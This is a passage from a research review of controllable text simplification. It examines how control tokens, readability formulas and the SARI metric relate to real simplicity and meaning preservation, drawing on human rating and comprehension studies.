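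In the other example, the prediction was wrong. The source explains that a few animals change colour, either with the seasons or much faster, as octopuses and their relatives do. The predicted length ratio was 0.6, while the references averaged 0.8, and the model left out the fast-changing animals. The output keeps the word "either" but gives only one option. Its SARI score was 36.61, higher than the 30.19 for the more complete output with fixed values. Per-sentence control can therefore prevent some errors and cause others, and SARI is a poor way to detect either effect.

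### Predicting the edit or describing the difficulty

Instead of predicting numbers, a system can predict what kind of edit a sentence needs. *Controllable Sentence Simplification via Operation Classification* (Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent, 2022) uses four operations: copying the sentence, rephrasing it, splitting it at a grammatical boundary such as a relative clause, and splitting it where two ideas are logically linked. A classifier picks the operation, and a BART model receives it as a control token.

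The classifier was 98% accurate on labels that the developers had assigned by rule, but much less accurate on labels from human annotators. The annotators hardly agreed with each other, averaging 0.246 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Often more than one operation would have been reasonable, just as more than one length can be.

On one set of Newsela sentences, BART scored 25.3 SARI without an operation token, 35.6 with predicted operations and 37.3 with oracle ones. Oracle operations scored only 1.7 points higher than predicted ones, probably because one of four categories reveals much less about the reference than five numbers do. With predicted operations, the model also reproduced 54% of the editors' splits, up from 25%, but most of its splits were in sentences that the editors hadn't split.

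Much of the ten-point gain came from ruling out copying for the whole dataset, a choice that fits the benchmark rather than any one sentence. The best classifier could not choose copying, and the test set contained no unchanged sentences. With a classifier that could choose copying, the score was 30.4. A BART model trained only on Newsela pairs reached 34.0 without any token. On ASSET, adding the operation tokens barely changed the score, from 33.7 to 33.8.

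Cripwell and colleagues also disagree with Agrawal and Carpuat about how to interpret unchanged sentences. Cripwell's group treated unchanged pairs as noise, assuming that someone had neglected to simplify them, and excluded them from the classifier's examples of copying. On Newsela, leaving a sentence unchanged can be correct for grade 8 but wrong for grade 3, and a classifier that doesn't receive the grade as input can't distinguish the two cases.

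Both kinds of token describe the rewrite, whereas *SimpCue* uses cues that describe what makes the source difficult, which someone could in principle judge without imagining the rewrite. It draws on public and institutional texts in Catalan, Spanish and Italian that experts had rewritten in an easy-to-read style. The experts also labelled each sentence with the guidelines that applied to it, such as using common words or addressing the reader directly. *SimpCue* adds these labels as cues to the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a chat model, without training it to follow them. For a more realistic test, it also uses cues that a simple classifier predicted from the source.

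| Cues in the prompt | SARI | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.54 | 13.4 |
| From experts | 39.22 | 14.6 |
| Predicted | 39.81 | 15.0 |

The SARI differences are too small to distinguish on 180 sentences. Expert cues did no better than predicted ones, so better prediction alone probably wouldn't help. In Spanish, both kinds of cue lowered SARI by about two points. However, the cues made the model address the reader directly more often ("when you send the request" instead of "when the request is sent") and spread the information over more sentences. The experiment can't show whether readers benefit from these changes. A model trained on such cues might use them more consistently.

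The result was similar for medical texts. According to an abstract in the *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Text Simplification, Accessibility and Readability* (2025), prompts that pointed out the jargon didn't consistently improve simplification, and the gains often came with lower readability.

Some recent systems check the finished text instead of predicting a setting. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 20 teams rewrote English texts for a given level of the European language scale. Most used large language models, and some revised their outputs repeatedly or had another model judge them. One approach in *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (2025) generates several versions of a paragraph and filters them by language level. The user supplies only the level,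 and the system doesn't need to predict how long the answer should be or how much the text should change. But it has to generate several texts to deliver one, and it may choose the wrong one if its measure of reading level is unreliable.

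## Whether each token controls its own attribute

Choosing a good value for each sentence helps only if the model changes the property the token names. A teacher who lowers WordRank wants easier words. If the model drops a clause instead, WordRank may still fall to the requested value, but the pupils lose information and the remaining words are as hard as before.

### How WordRank can fall without easier words

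WordRank depends on the word at the third quartile of a sentence's frequency ranks, so many changes to the other words don't affect it. In a nine-word source sentence with ranks 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600, 3,000, 8,000 and 20,000, the word at the third quartile has rank 3,000. The table shows how four possible edits would affect the ratio. Where the quartile falls between two words, the calculation interpolates between them.

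| Edit | WordRank ratio |
|---|---|
| Replace the rarest word with one of rank 4,000 | 1.00 |
| Replace the rarest word with one of rank 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Delete the rarest word | 0.85 |
| Keep the rarest word and add three words of rank 300 | 0.85 |

The first edit is a real simplification, but it doesn't change WordRank. Deleting the word lowers the ratio slightly more than replacing it with a very common one. Padding the sentence with common words lowers the ratio as much as deletion does, although it leaves the hardest word in place.

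A training pair gets the same token whichever of these edits its writer made. The model therefore learns to associate 0.85 with all of them, which helps explain why the ACCESS model with only a WordRank token mostly shortened its sentences. Frequency is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Many young children know the word "dinosaur", and a common word such as "bank" can have an unfamiliar sense.

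### Substitutions that come and go

Li and Shardlow give an example of how WordRank interacts with the other tokens. Their source sentence summarises a novel in which a character, Shade, "impetuously defies" a law and "inadvertently initiates" events that force his colony into "premature migration". They first lowered WordRank to 0.4 and kept the other three tokens at 1.0. They then set the similarity token to 0.8, which allows more rewriting, and tried WordRank at 0.4 and 0.2.

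| WordRank | Similarity | Main changes to the source | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | "impetuously" becomes "deliberately" | 24.58 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | "impetuously defies" becomes "does not follow" | 25.95 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | "impetuously defies" returns | 19.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | "does not follow"; "starts" for "initiates"; "move away" for "premature migration" | 39.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | The same, except that "premature migration" returns | 32.22 |

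Two requests for easier words produced harder ones. The substitutions are also mixed in quality. "Deliberately" is more common than "impetuously" but changes the meaning, because impetuous acts aren't planned. "Does not follow" is plain English, but it drops the adverb. "Inadvertently" remained at every setting.

The biggest improvement came from changing the similarity token. A similarity of 1.0 means the model should leave the characters unchanged, which conflicts with a request for different words. Li and Shardlow similarly note that a model can't shorten a sentence while keeping everything else identical.

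The low WordRank values are also unusual. The values for ASSET's human references centre on about 0.9, and references for the same sentence typically differ by only about 0.05. If the training data is similar, it contains few good examples at 0.4 or 0.2. One example isn't enough to tell how often such reversals happen, but a search for the best average SARI wouldn't reveal them.

The token for syntactic depth also has side effects. Another of Li and Shardlow's source sentences lists the four gospels and gives a date range for all of them. With the token set to 0.8, the model split the sentence, as intended, but left the Gospel of John out of the list. At 0.6, it gave John a separate sentence and applied the dates only to that gospel. Lowering the value to 0.4 changed nothing further.

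Interactions between tokens also make it hard to simplify text for a particular reader. In *Target-Level Sentence Simplification as Controlled Paraphrasing*, Kew and Ebling (2022) tried to produce Newsela's four levels of simplification with the MUSS method, searching for the token values that gave the best SARI at each level. They found the values hard to determine for each level, and hard to set by intuition because it is unclear how the tokens interact.

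| Target level | Reading grade, editors | Reading grade, MUSS | Length ratio, editors | Length ratio, MUSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 7.97 | 7.75 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6.41 | 7.27 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 4.91 | 5.19 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 4 (simplest) | 3.40 | 5.61 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The MUSS outputs for the simplest level were harder to read than those for level 3. They were also much shorter than the editors' versions at every level. At level 4, the editors turned each source sentence into 1.79 sentences on average, while MUSS produced 1.04. MUSS lowered the reading grade largely by cutting text, even though one of its tokens is meant to control sentence structure.

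A model can lower the reading grade without shortening the text. Kew and Ebling also steered a paraphrasing model with a classifier that, at each step, judges how likely the text so far is to belong to the target level. The outputs had grades of 8.81, 7.42, 6.44 and 4.60 for the four levels and stayed within 6% of the source's length. As a side effect, the model wrote 2.14 sentences per source at level 4, more than the editors did, and Kew and Ebling warn that some of these may be repetition or invented content.

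### Control depends on what varies in the training data

Hubarava and Gao take a position between real control and calibration to the benchmark. They argue that a model can learn to control an attribute only if the attribute varies enough in its training data, and that researchers can confirm that it has learned to only by measuring compliance. If so, the same method could give real control over reading grade and almost none over length.

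The information-theory argument from the first section supports them. Suppose 90% of the training pairs carry the length label 1.0, and the rest are spread evenly over ten other labels. The token can lower the average loss by at most 0.8 bits per sentence, compared with 5.3 bits for 40 equally common labels, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn what the rare labels mean.

Kew and Ebling's results fit this too. They trained BART on 4,469 Newsela pairs with a single token for the target level. At the mildest level, where source and target differ least, the model copied 89% of the sentences, while the editors left 44% unchanged. At the simplest level, it copied 24%, against the editors' 9%. The simplest level had the fewest training pairs, 841 against 1,341 for the mildest, yet it was the level where the model had the highest SARI of the four systems. A clear difference between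 source and target seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

### Measuring compliance in ten chat models

Hubarava and Gao trained their ten models on medical sentences, public administration sentences, a sample of WikiLarge and whole Newsela articles. Each token specified either a score on one of three readability formulas or a length ratio in characters or words. They trained a separate model for each token, so the study doesn't cover interactions between tokens.

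For a requested value v, an output ŷ and a function a that measures the attribute, their compliance error over N examples is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\, a(\hat{y}_i) - v_i \,\right|$$

The table gives the lowest and highest errors among the six models in the main experiment. Most of the highest errors come from the smallest Mistral model.

| Dataset | Error in reading grade (FKGL) | Error in length ratio (characters) |
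|---|---|---|
| Public administration | 1.03 to 2.56 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Medical | 2.34 to 6.53 | 0.18 to 0.70 |
| WikiLarge | 2.24 to 8.24 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Newsela articles | 2.35 to 26.46 | 0.26 to 1.39 |

Larger models weren't always more accurate. On the administration texts, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model missed the requested grade by 1.11 on average, while the 8-billion-parameter model missed it by 2.18. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Hubarava and Gao updated all the weights of the smaller models but used a lighter training method for the larger ones.

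Hubarava and Gao conclude that the models learned readability more consistently than length, which hardly varies in the three sentence-level datasets. The two columns of errors can't be used to confirm this because grades and ratios have different scales, and Hubarava and Gao acknowledge that they can't compare errors across attributes.

They also scored the outputs with SARI and with LENS, a metric trained to predict human ratings of simplifications. The next table compares Llama models before and after training with the tokens in three cases where the measures disagree.

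| Model, data and token | SARI | LENS | Compliance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, public administration, reading grade | 23.03 → 41.81 | 69.34 → 55.42 | 6.46 → 2.18 |
| 1B, WikiLarge, reading grade | 40.55 → 38.21 | 50.55 → 61.55 | 3.66 → 4.25 |
| 1B, Newsela, length | 33.25 → 34.45 | 44.51 → 36.46 | 0.35 → 0.72 |

In the first case, the model's output followed the token more closely and moved closer to the references, but its LENS score fell. In the second, only LENS improved, and in the third, only SARI did. A developer who looked at a single score could wrongly conclude that a token controls its attribute, or that it doesn't.

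Even a low compliance error can have little to do with easier text. In one medical example, two Llama models produced the same words about leg pain, but one used a full stop where the other used a semicolon. That difference alone changed the Automated Readability Index grade by almost eight, from 11.8 with the full stop to 19.6 with the semicolon. Neither was close to the requested grade of 15.2.

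Hubarava and Gao also tried to give the models a clearer signal by removing pairs in which any of the three readability scores did not fall. This usually made the best models less accurate. On the administration texts, the error of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 1.03 to 2.57 grades. Hubarava and Gao suggest that the filter removed useful variety or left too little data. Another possible reason is that the filter also removed test sentences that needed little or no change, on which a model can copy the source and have only a small error.

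### Comparing the models with a constant guess

Hubarava and Gao used only oracle values as targets, and they don't report how well a model would do if it ignored the token. The estimates that follow are not theirs and depend on assumptions about how the targets were distributed.

If the length ratios in a dataset followed a bell curve around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a model that always kept the source's length would miss by 0.04 on average, which equals the best result on the administration texts. If the standard deviation were 0.10, the same model would miss by 0.08, twice the error of the best models. The published averages don't show which standard deviation is closer to the real one.

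This could also explain why the results seem to contradict the study's conclusion that length is harder to learn than reading grade. Training lowered the Llama models' length error in seven of eight comparisons, but it raised the smallest model's error in reading grade on both the medical sentences and WikiLarge. Before training, the smallest model missed the length ratio by 1.23 on the medical sentences and 1.60 on WikiLarge. Learning to write roughly as much as the source would remove most of an error that large, whatever ratio the token specified.

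Reading grade needs the same check. In Kew and Ebling's Newsela sample, the average grades of the four levels range from 3.40 to 7.97. If the levels were equally common, always guessing a grade between 5 and 6 would miss the level averages by a mean of 1.5 grades. Variation within each level would increase that error. The best model in Hubarava and Gao's experiment missed by 2.35 grades on whole articles, so it may not have beaten a constant guess, though the two samples may differ.

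A fairer measure is how much of the constant guess's error the model removes:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{the model's compliance error}}{\text{the error of always guessing the median target}}$$

A skill of 1 is perfect compliance, and a skill of 0 is no better than ignoring the token. Li and Shardlow's value predictors show that a small error can be misleading when an attribute hardly varies. Their WordRank predictor had the smallest root-mean-square error of the four, 0.063, compared with 0.121 for length. But WordRank varies so little that always predicting its average would have given an error of only about 0.058. Always predicting the average length would have given an error of 0.18, so of these two predictors, only the one for length did better than the average.

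Even skill above zero doesn't prove that the model used the token, because the source sentence also contains clues about the reference. A simple check is to give each test sentence another sentence's token. If the outputs stay the same, the token isn't controlling anything.

### Asking a current model for a reading level

Users can ask today's chat models for a reading level in ordinary words, without the models being specially trained for it. The output usually shifts in the right direction but misses the requested level.

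*RephQA* (2025) tested four open models on public health questions, asking for answers at Flesch-Kincaid grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The answers became harder as the requested grade rose, but the models tended to write below the requested level. They also underestimated the grade of difficult text when asked to estimate it, so part of the problem may be that they can't reliably identify the requested level.

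In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in three small commercial models, including GPT-5 mini. They asked for passages on a given topic at five difficulty levels, each defined as a band of school grades. Only 21% to 32% of the passages fell within the requested band, although their lengths were within about 10% of the request. The text was roughly two or three grades too easy at the two easiest levels and about nine to twelve grades too hard at the two hardest. The middles of the easiest and hardest bands are 10 grades apart, but the passages written for them were more than 20 grades apart. A user would have to learn how each model's output differs from the requested level.

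Control of vocabulary level is the closest comparison with WordRank. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) asked models to rewrite Wikipedia passages for language learners using only words at or below a given level. The prompt told the models not to shorten or omit anything, which ruled out deleting hard words. At A1, the lowest English level, 45.1% of the content words in GPT-5.2's rewrites met the requirement. The average across all models tested was 42.6%, compared with 20.2% for the original text. All the models ran without extended reasoning, and newer ones have since replaced them.

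The score counts any word missing from the vocabulary lists as too hard, so 100% may be out of reach. Still, after Jeong and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, it scored 66.9% over the two lowest English levels, compared with 59.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.4% for GPT-5.2. It also scored higher for preserving meaning. Both scores were part of its training reward, which gave it an advantage over the prompted models.

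In one of its outputs, pigeon photography "was made" in 1907 at level A2 and "was first created" at B2. A vocabulary control should produce this kind of difference in word choice. But both versions called the inventor "a man", where the original called him an apothecary.

### Checking the output until it passes

Developers can get much closer to a target by measuring each draft and revising it. Zhou and colleagues built a loop around the language model:

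1. Ordinary code computes the average of four readability formulas for an existing passage.
2. If the result is outside the target band, the model replaces words, restructures sentences or does both.
3. The code accepts the edit if the grade moves towards the middle of the band or lands inside it, and if enough of the source's names, numbers and keywords survive.
4. The loop stops when the passage is inside the band or after five rounds.

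Between 92.5% and 98.8% of the passages reached their band, in fewer than two rounds on average. Zhou and colleagues point out that the same number guides the loop and determines whether it has succeeded. They call the result "close to tautological" as evidence about difficulty for human readers. The content check would also miss a change from "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent".

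The same problem affected the TSAR 2025 shared task. Alva-Manchego and colleagues had language teachers rewrite 100 English passages for level A2 and the next level up, B1. They trained a classifier to estimate the level of each system's outputs. Half of a system's score came from how far the classifier's estimates were from the target level, and the other half from how closely its text matched the meaning of the source and the teacher's version.

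Three of the 48 runs had an error of exactly zero, while the teachers' own rewrites had an error of about 0.6 levels on the same classifier. The winning team generated up to 120 versions of each text with six language models and chose among them partly by estimated level. The second-placed team used the organisers' classifier to choose. These systems calibrated their outputs to the measure, much as a search over token values calibrates to SARI. No experts checked whether the texts suited learners at those levels.

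Each text had one target of A2 and one of B1, so a system that always wrote at one of those levels would be right half the time and one level off the other half. Its root mean square error, the measure used in the competition, would be √0.5, or 0.71. Seventeen of the 48 runs did worse than that. Some of them may have made the texts easier, but their scores are not evidence that they could distinguish between the two levels.

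### What a claim of control should have to pass

Four tests would distinguish control over an attribute from a good average score. Each varies the requested value for the same source text, which most published evaluations don't do.

1. **Steady response.** Each step in the requested value should move the attribute in the requested direction, by about the requested amount. The WordRank examples fail on direction. The prompted models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment got the order of the levels right but overreacted by a factor of about two.
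2. **Skill.** The compliance error should be well below that of a constant guess, and it should rise sharply when the tokens are shuffled between sentences.
3. **Small side effects.** Changing one token should leave the other attributes mostly alone.
4. **Sensible behaviour at unusual values.** Beyond the range of the training data, the model should either continue in the same direction or stop at the last value it can handle.

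For side effects, a researcher could raise the value v of each token j by a small amount, measure every attribute a, and record the results in a grid:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{change in attribute } a_i}{\text{change in requested value } v_j}$$

With ideal control, each token would have a response of 1 on its own attribute and 0 on the others. Real tokens can't fully achieve this because some attributes constrain each other. For example, a sentence much shorter than its source can't have a high LevSim. For WordRank, the grid should also include the shares of rare source words that the model replaced, kept and deleted, since the ratio alone can't distinguish these.

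Unusual token values matter because users don't know which values the training data covers. Li and Shardlow lowered the similarity token on a sentence about storm damage along the Atlantic coast and as far inland as West Virginia. At 0.8 and 0.6 the model returned the same good simplification. At 0.4 it placed the damage in West Virginia, but SARI barely changed, from 44.30 to 44.33. At 0.2 it replaced the source's content with a claim that the National Hurricane Center had called the storm a "major hurricane".

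## Whether readers get simpler and accurate text

SARI hardly changed when the model wrongly placed the storm damage in West Virginia, an error that would mislead readers. People who judge a text without seeing the benchmark's references can't reward it for resembling them, so the gains from control tokens should disappear in their judgments if they come from calibration to the benchmark and remain if the tokens give real control.

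The results of human evaluation depend heavily on what researchers ask people to do. People who rate a sentence for simplicity may prefer a version with half its content missing, so a system that gains by cutting content could still score well. This is harder when people have to answer questions about the content.

### Ratings of ACCESS and MUSS

*MUSS* reports ratings by volunteer native speakers, five for English and two each for French and Spanish. They scored 50 simplifications from each system on a scale from 0 to 4 for preserved meaning (adequacy), fluency and simplicity. Only one person rated each simplification. The table gives the English results, on sentences from ASSET, with 95% confidence intervals.

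| Text | Meaning | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | 3.10 ± 0.32 | 3.46 ± 0.28 | 1.40 ± 0.29 |
| MUSS, mined paraphrases only | 3.20 ± 0.28 | 3.84 ± 0.14 | 1.88 ± 0.33 |
| MUSS, with labelled simplifications | 3.12 ± 0.34 | 3.90 ± 0.14 | 2.22 ± 0.36 |
| Human simplifications | 3.44 ± 0.28 | 3.78 ± 0.17 | 1.80 ± 0.28 |

Human raters ranked the three systems for simplicity in the same order as their SARI scores, and their ratings support the improvement from ACCESS to MUSS. They rated the better MUSS model 0.82 points simpler than ACCESS, well beyond the margin of error, and found that it kept the meaning about equally well. Its 0.42-point lead over the human simplifications is within the margin.

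But the ratings don't show that control tokens caused the improvement. *MUSS* credits the high simplicity to "the control mechanism", yet ACCESS has the same mechanism. MUSS differs from ACCESS mainly in its pretrained network and training data. The volunteers saw no outputs from BART without tokens, and Sheang and Saggion's raters saw none from T5 without them. For both networks, only automatic scores compare outputs with and without tokens.

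In French, MUSS scored eight SARI points more than the system that simplified by way of English. The volunteers rated the two almost equally simple (1.22 and 1.16), but found MUSS much better at preserving meaning (2.88 against 1.78) and more fluent (3.50 against 2.10). A large lead in SARI can evidently reflect a real improvement that has little to do with simplicity.

The Spanish references themselves got poor ratings, 2.18 for meaning and 1.26 for simplicity, because software had matched some source sentences with the wrong simplified ones. Searching over token values on data like this partly tunes the model towards mismatched sentences.

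### Simplicity ratings and lost meaning

Schwarzer and Kauchak, in *Human Evaluation for Text Simplification*, measured how often simplicity comes at the expense of meaning. They took 100 Wikipedia sentences in five versions: the original, a human simplification and the outputs of three older systems. Ten crowdworkers rated each version. Ratings for simplicity and preserved meaning were negatively correlated (R² = 0.21, or r ≈ −0.46). Schwarzer and Kauchak attribute this to the removal of material, which makes a sentence both simpler and less complete. They warn that a system that improves on one rating but not the other may only have traded one quality for the other.

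Part of the correlation comes from the design, because an original sentence keeps all its meaning and is no simpler. Still, *ASSET* reports a similar pattern for system outputs alone. The more characters a system changed, the lower people rated how well the output preserved meaning. Perhaps systems make more mistakes when they edit more, or raters distrust any change.

Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2021), in *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification*, give an example of raters giving a high score to a sentence that had lost information. The source sentence calls Jeddah the principal gateway to Mecca, then explains that Mecca is Islam's holiest city and that Muslims who are able must visit it once. The system kept only the part about the gateway. Raters judging whether the sentence had a simpler structure gave it 2, the highest score on a scale from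 −2 to 2. A simplicity rating therefore can't rule out a calibration artefact unless someone also checks the meaning.

### When SARI agrees with human judges

Alva-Manchego and colleagues collected new ratings to test the metrics. They took 100 outputs from each of six systems, including ACCESS, and had 15 crowdworkers rate how strongly they agreed that the output was easier to understand than the original. They correlated these ratings with each metric's scores, using the ASSET references.

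| Metric | All 600 outputs | Half rated less simple | Half rated simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision version) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| SARI | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.36 means that SARI accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings, and for 2% among the simpler half of the outputs. Splitting the data in half tends to weaken any correlation, but it fell much more in the simpler half than in the other. Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that a low score is a fairly good sign of a bad simplification, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good one. This is a problem for a search over token values, which spends its last trials choosing among settings that all score well.

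SARI correlated better with human judgments on an older set of 372 outputs, for which raters had counted the successful paraphrases. The correlation was only 0.33, but no other metric's was higher. SARI was designed to evaluate paraphrasing, while control tokens can also make a model split and shorten sentences.

These figures describe single sentences, whereas developers average SARI over hundreds or thousands. Averaging removes much of the noise, so SARI may be better for comparing whole systems than for scoring one output. BERTScore's lead may overstate how well it measures simplicity. *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021) found that people's ratings of different qualities are correlated on system outputs, which creates spurious correlations for the metrics. For example, a garbled sentence is hard to understand, so a metric that detects garbling will seem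 to measure simplicity.

### Lowering the reading grade with full stops

The Flesch-Kincaid formula depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word, so splitting a sentence at any point with a full stop lowers the grade. One sentence that Alva-Manchego and colleagues discuss is "Graham attended Wheaton College from 1939 to 1943 ...". A system replaced the comma and "when" with a full stop and started a new sentence with "He".

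The original has 16 words and, with the years read aloud, 37 syllables. Its grade is

$$0.39 \times \frac{16}{1} + 11.8 \times \frac{37}{16} - 15.59 = 17.9$$

The split version has 15 words, 36 syllables and two sentences:

$$0.39 \times \frac{15}{2} + 11.8 \times \frac{36}{15} - 15.59 = 15.7$$

The grade falls by more than two years, although the reader gets the same facts in nearly the same words. The raters gave this split only 0.33 on the scale from −2 to 2. If the system had only added a full stop after "Wheaton" in the original, the result would be nonsense, but its grade would be 14.8, lower than for the sensible split, because it would keep the short word "when", which lowers the average number of syllables per word.

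Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, edited the Newsela outputs of five systems to lower their Flesch-Kincaid grade. For one system, inserting a full stop at a random place in every sentence lowered the grade from 5.0 to 1.4, while SARI fell only from 36.3 to 36.1. When they also replaced the longest word in each sentence with "the", the grade fell to 0.2 and SARI to 36.0. BLEU dropped more, from 23.7 to 17.1. Inserting full stops in one sentence in ten was enough to give this system the lowest grade of the three strongest systems.

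No developer would do this on purpose, but a model can learn a milder version of it. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend reporting sentence length, syllables per word and the share of split sentences separately. Their figures for Hybrid, an older system, show why. Hybrid cut the average sentence from 23.1 to 12.4 words, but syllables per word barely changed, from 1.35 to 1.33. Under the formula, shorter sentences account for about 4.2 grades of its 4.4-grade improvement. Hybrid never split a sentence, so it shortened them by deleting words.

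The formula works better on text by competent writers. It came from a study of 531 US Navy personnel reading passages from training manuals, which were presumably punctuated correctly. *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* found that the formula measures simplicity well when people wrote the simplifications.

### Testing readers with questions

A comprehension test can detect missing information even when the omission raises a text's simplicity rating. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) tested 112 native English speakers on paragraphs adapted from newspaper articles. For each paragraph, readers saw the original, a human simplification or the output of one of nine systems, and answered three multiple-choice questions about the original. They could also answer that the text didn't support any of the options. There were 180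 questions for each version. The control-token systems used the settings their developers recommended.

| Text | Words per paragraph | SARI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 137 | | 78.3% |
| Human simplification | 118 | | 77.2% |
| MUSS, with labelled simplifications | 127 | 45.1 | 76.1% |
| T5 with control tokens | 135 | 44.8 | 74.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 123 | 41.4 | 74.4% |
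| MUSS, mined paraphrases only | 125 | 40.7 | 73.3% |
| Grade-token model, set to grade 7 | 133 | 29.3 | 70.6% |
| Grade-token model, set to grade 5 | 124 | 38.4 | 67.8% |
| Edit-based model, set to grade 7 | 135 | 30.5 | 69.4% |
| Edit-based model, set to grade 5 | 131 | 39.7 | 69.4% |
| Keep It Simple | 74 | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Readers of the better MUSS model's text answered only four fewer questions correctly than readers of the original. This is good evidence that a tuned control-token system can keep most of the information. It is little help in judging whether the text was easier, because native speakers did no better with the human simplifications than with the originals.

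Keep It Simple, a system trained by reinforcement learning without labelled simplifications, cut nearly half the words, and its readers could answer only a fifth of the questions. Yet it had a higher SARI score than the two models set to grade 7, whose readers answered about 70%.

Agrawal and Carpuat emphasise that readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable even for the best system. But readers also marked 12% to 14% as unanswerable for human-written texts, so the system added few unanswerable questions. Deleted phrases seem to have been a major cause of those it did add.

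SARI ranked the nine systems fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 with correct answers. None of the other metrics exceeded 0.42 in absolute value. But SARI was misleading for the two models that were each run at two control values. Changing the target from grade 7 to grade 5 raised SARI by about nine points for both models, while correct answers fell by five questions for one and stayed the same for the other. For native speakers, the higher score brought no gain in understanding, and possibly a small loss.

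Simplification can help people understand texts outside their own field. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read original or simplified texts on subjects they hadn't studied. The simplified texts came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals, and the gain remained when readers couldn't look back at the text. The gain was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points. The model had instructions to lose as little information as possible and no numerical setting to vary.

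### Readers with intellectual disabilities

Neither study tested the people who most depend on simplified text. *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 adults with intellectual disabilities and 18 without. Each person read 12 German texts on a tablet, some in the original, some simplified by experts and some simplified by a neural network. Participants with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and those without answered 92.8% correctly.

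Automatic simplification had only a modest effect on comprehension for the readers with disabilities, although they tended to rate the automatic versions as slightly easier than the originals. The other group rated the automatic versions no easier and probably understood them slightly less well. Säuberli and colleagues had to drop 9 of the 48 questions for the automatic versions because the network had removed or changed the information needed to answer them. This made the comparison of difficulty fairer, but readers outside the study would still lose that information.

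For the readers with disabilities, comprehension questions were the most reliable of the four measures and ratings were the least reliable. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that some readers may have lost motivation and given ratings more or less at random. The usual method is to have crowdworkers rate simplicity, but they are not the intended readers, and collecting ratings from the intended readers instead might not help much.

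None of these studies varies a control value and then measures comprehension in the intended readers. The comparison of grades 5 and 7 comes closest, but its participants were native speakers. To test this directly, researchers would give language learners, for example, the same passage at several length ratios or WordRank values, and count a question as failed if the simplified text no longer contained the answer. Without such a test, the claim that users can pick the value that suits them is supported only by changes in the text.

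### Expert review of medical abstracts

Errors matter more when patients read about their own illness. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held in 2023 and 2024 at the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual event for testing language systems. Teams rewrote research abstracts sentence by sentence for the public. Science writers rated the results on three-point scales for several aspects of simplicity and accuracy, and the organisers converted the averages to scores from 0 to 100.

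In the second round of judging in 2023, the human versions averaged 93.6 for simplicity and 96.2 for accuracy. The best system, a language model that the organisers prompted, scored 91.5 for simplicity and 97.7 for accuracy. Individual human writers ranged from 89.6 to 97.3 for simplicity, so the system's simplicity score was within the human range. However, it was below the human average at splitting long sentences and explaining terms.

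SARI scores matched the experts' opinions poorly, even with four human references for every sentence. In the first round, the organisers' system had a SARI score of 35.9, and the experts gave it their highest overall score, 92.8. Another team's system had a similar SARI score, 34.5, but the experts gave it 20.4. Knappich and colleagues' system had the highest SARI score, 44.7, but the experts rated it slightly below the organisers' system. Of all the metrics tested, SARI and one designed for sentence splitting had the weakest correlations with the experts' scores.

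This seems to contradict the reading test, where SARI ranked systems well. One likely reason is that a prompted language model can write an accurate, plain sentence that shares few words with any reference, while a model trained on the references' style matches more of their words. Most systems in the reading test had learned from existing simplifications.

The experts' scores also give mixed evidence of a trade-off between simplicity and meaning. Across the abstracts judged in 2024, simplicity had no strong negative correlation with accuracy or completeness, and even brevity and completeness had a slightly positive correlation. But weak systems that do badly on everything could hide a trade-off among the good ones. The most complete of the 19 entries scored 94.7 for completeness but 48.8 for simplicity, while the simplest scored 81.2 for completeness and 92.3 for simplicity.

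### Using automatic scores to compare settings

A developer still needs automatic scores because a search with 64 trials on 2,000 sentences produces 128,000 outputs, far more than people can rate. Comparing settings of one model also avoids some of the style differences that make SARI unreliable between systems. Low scores are informative, so a search can at least discard bad settings without human ratings.

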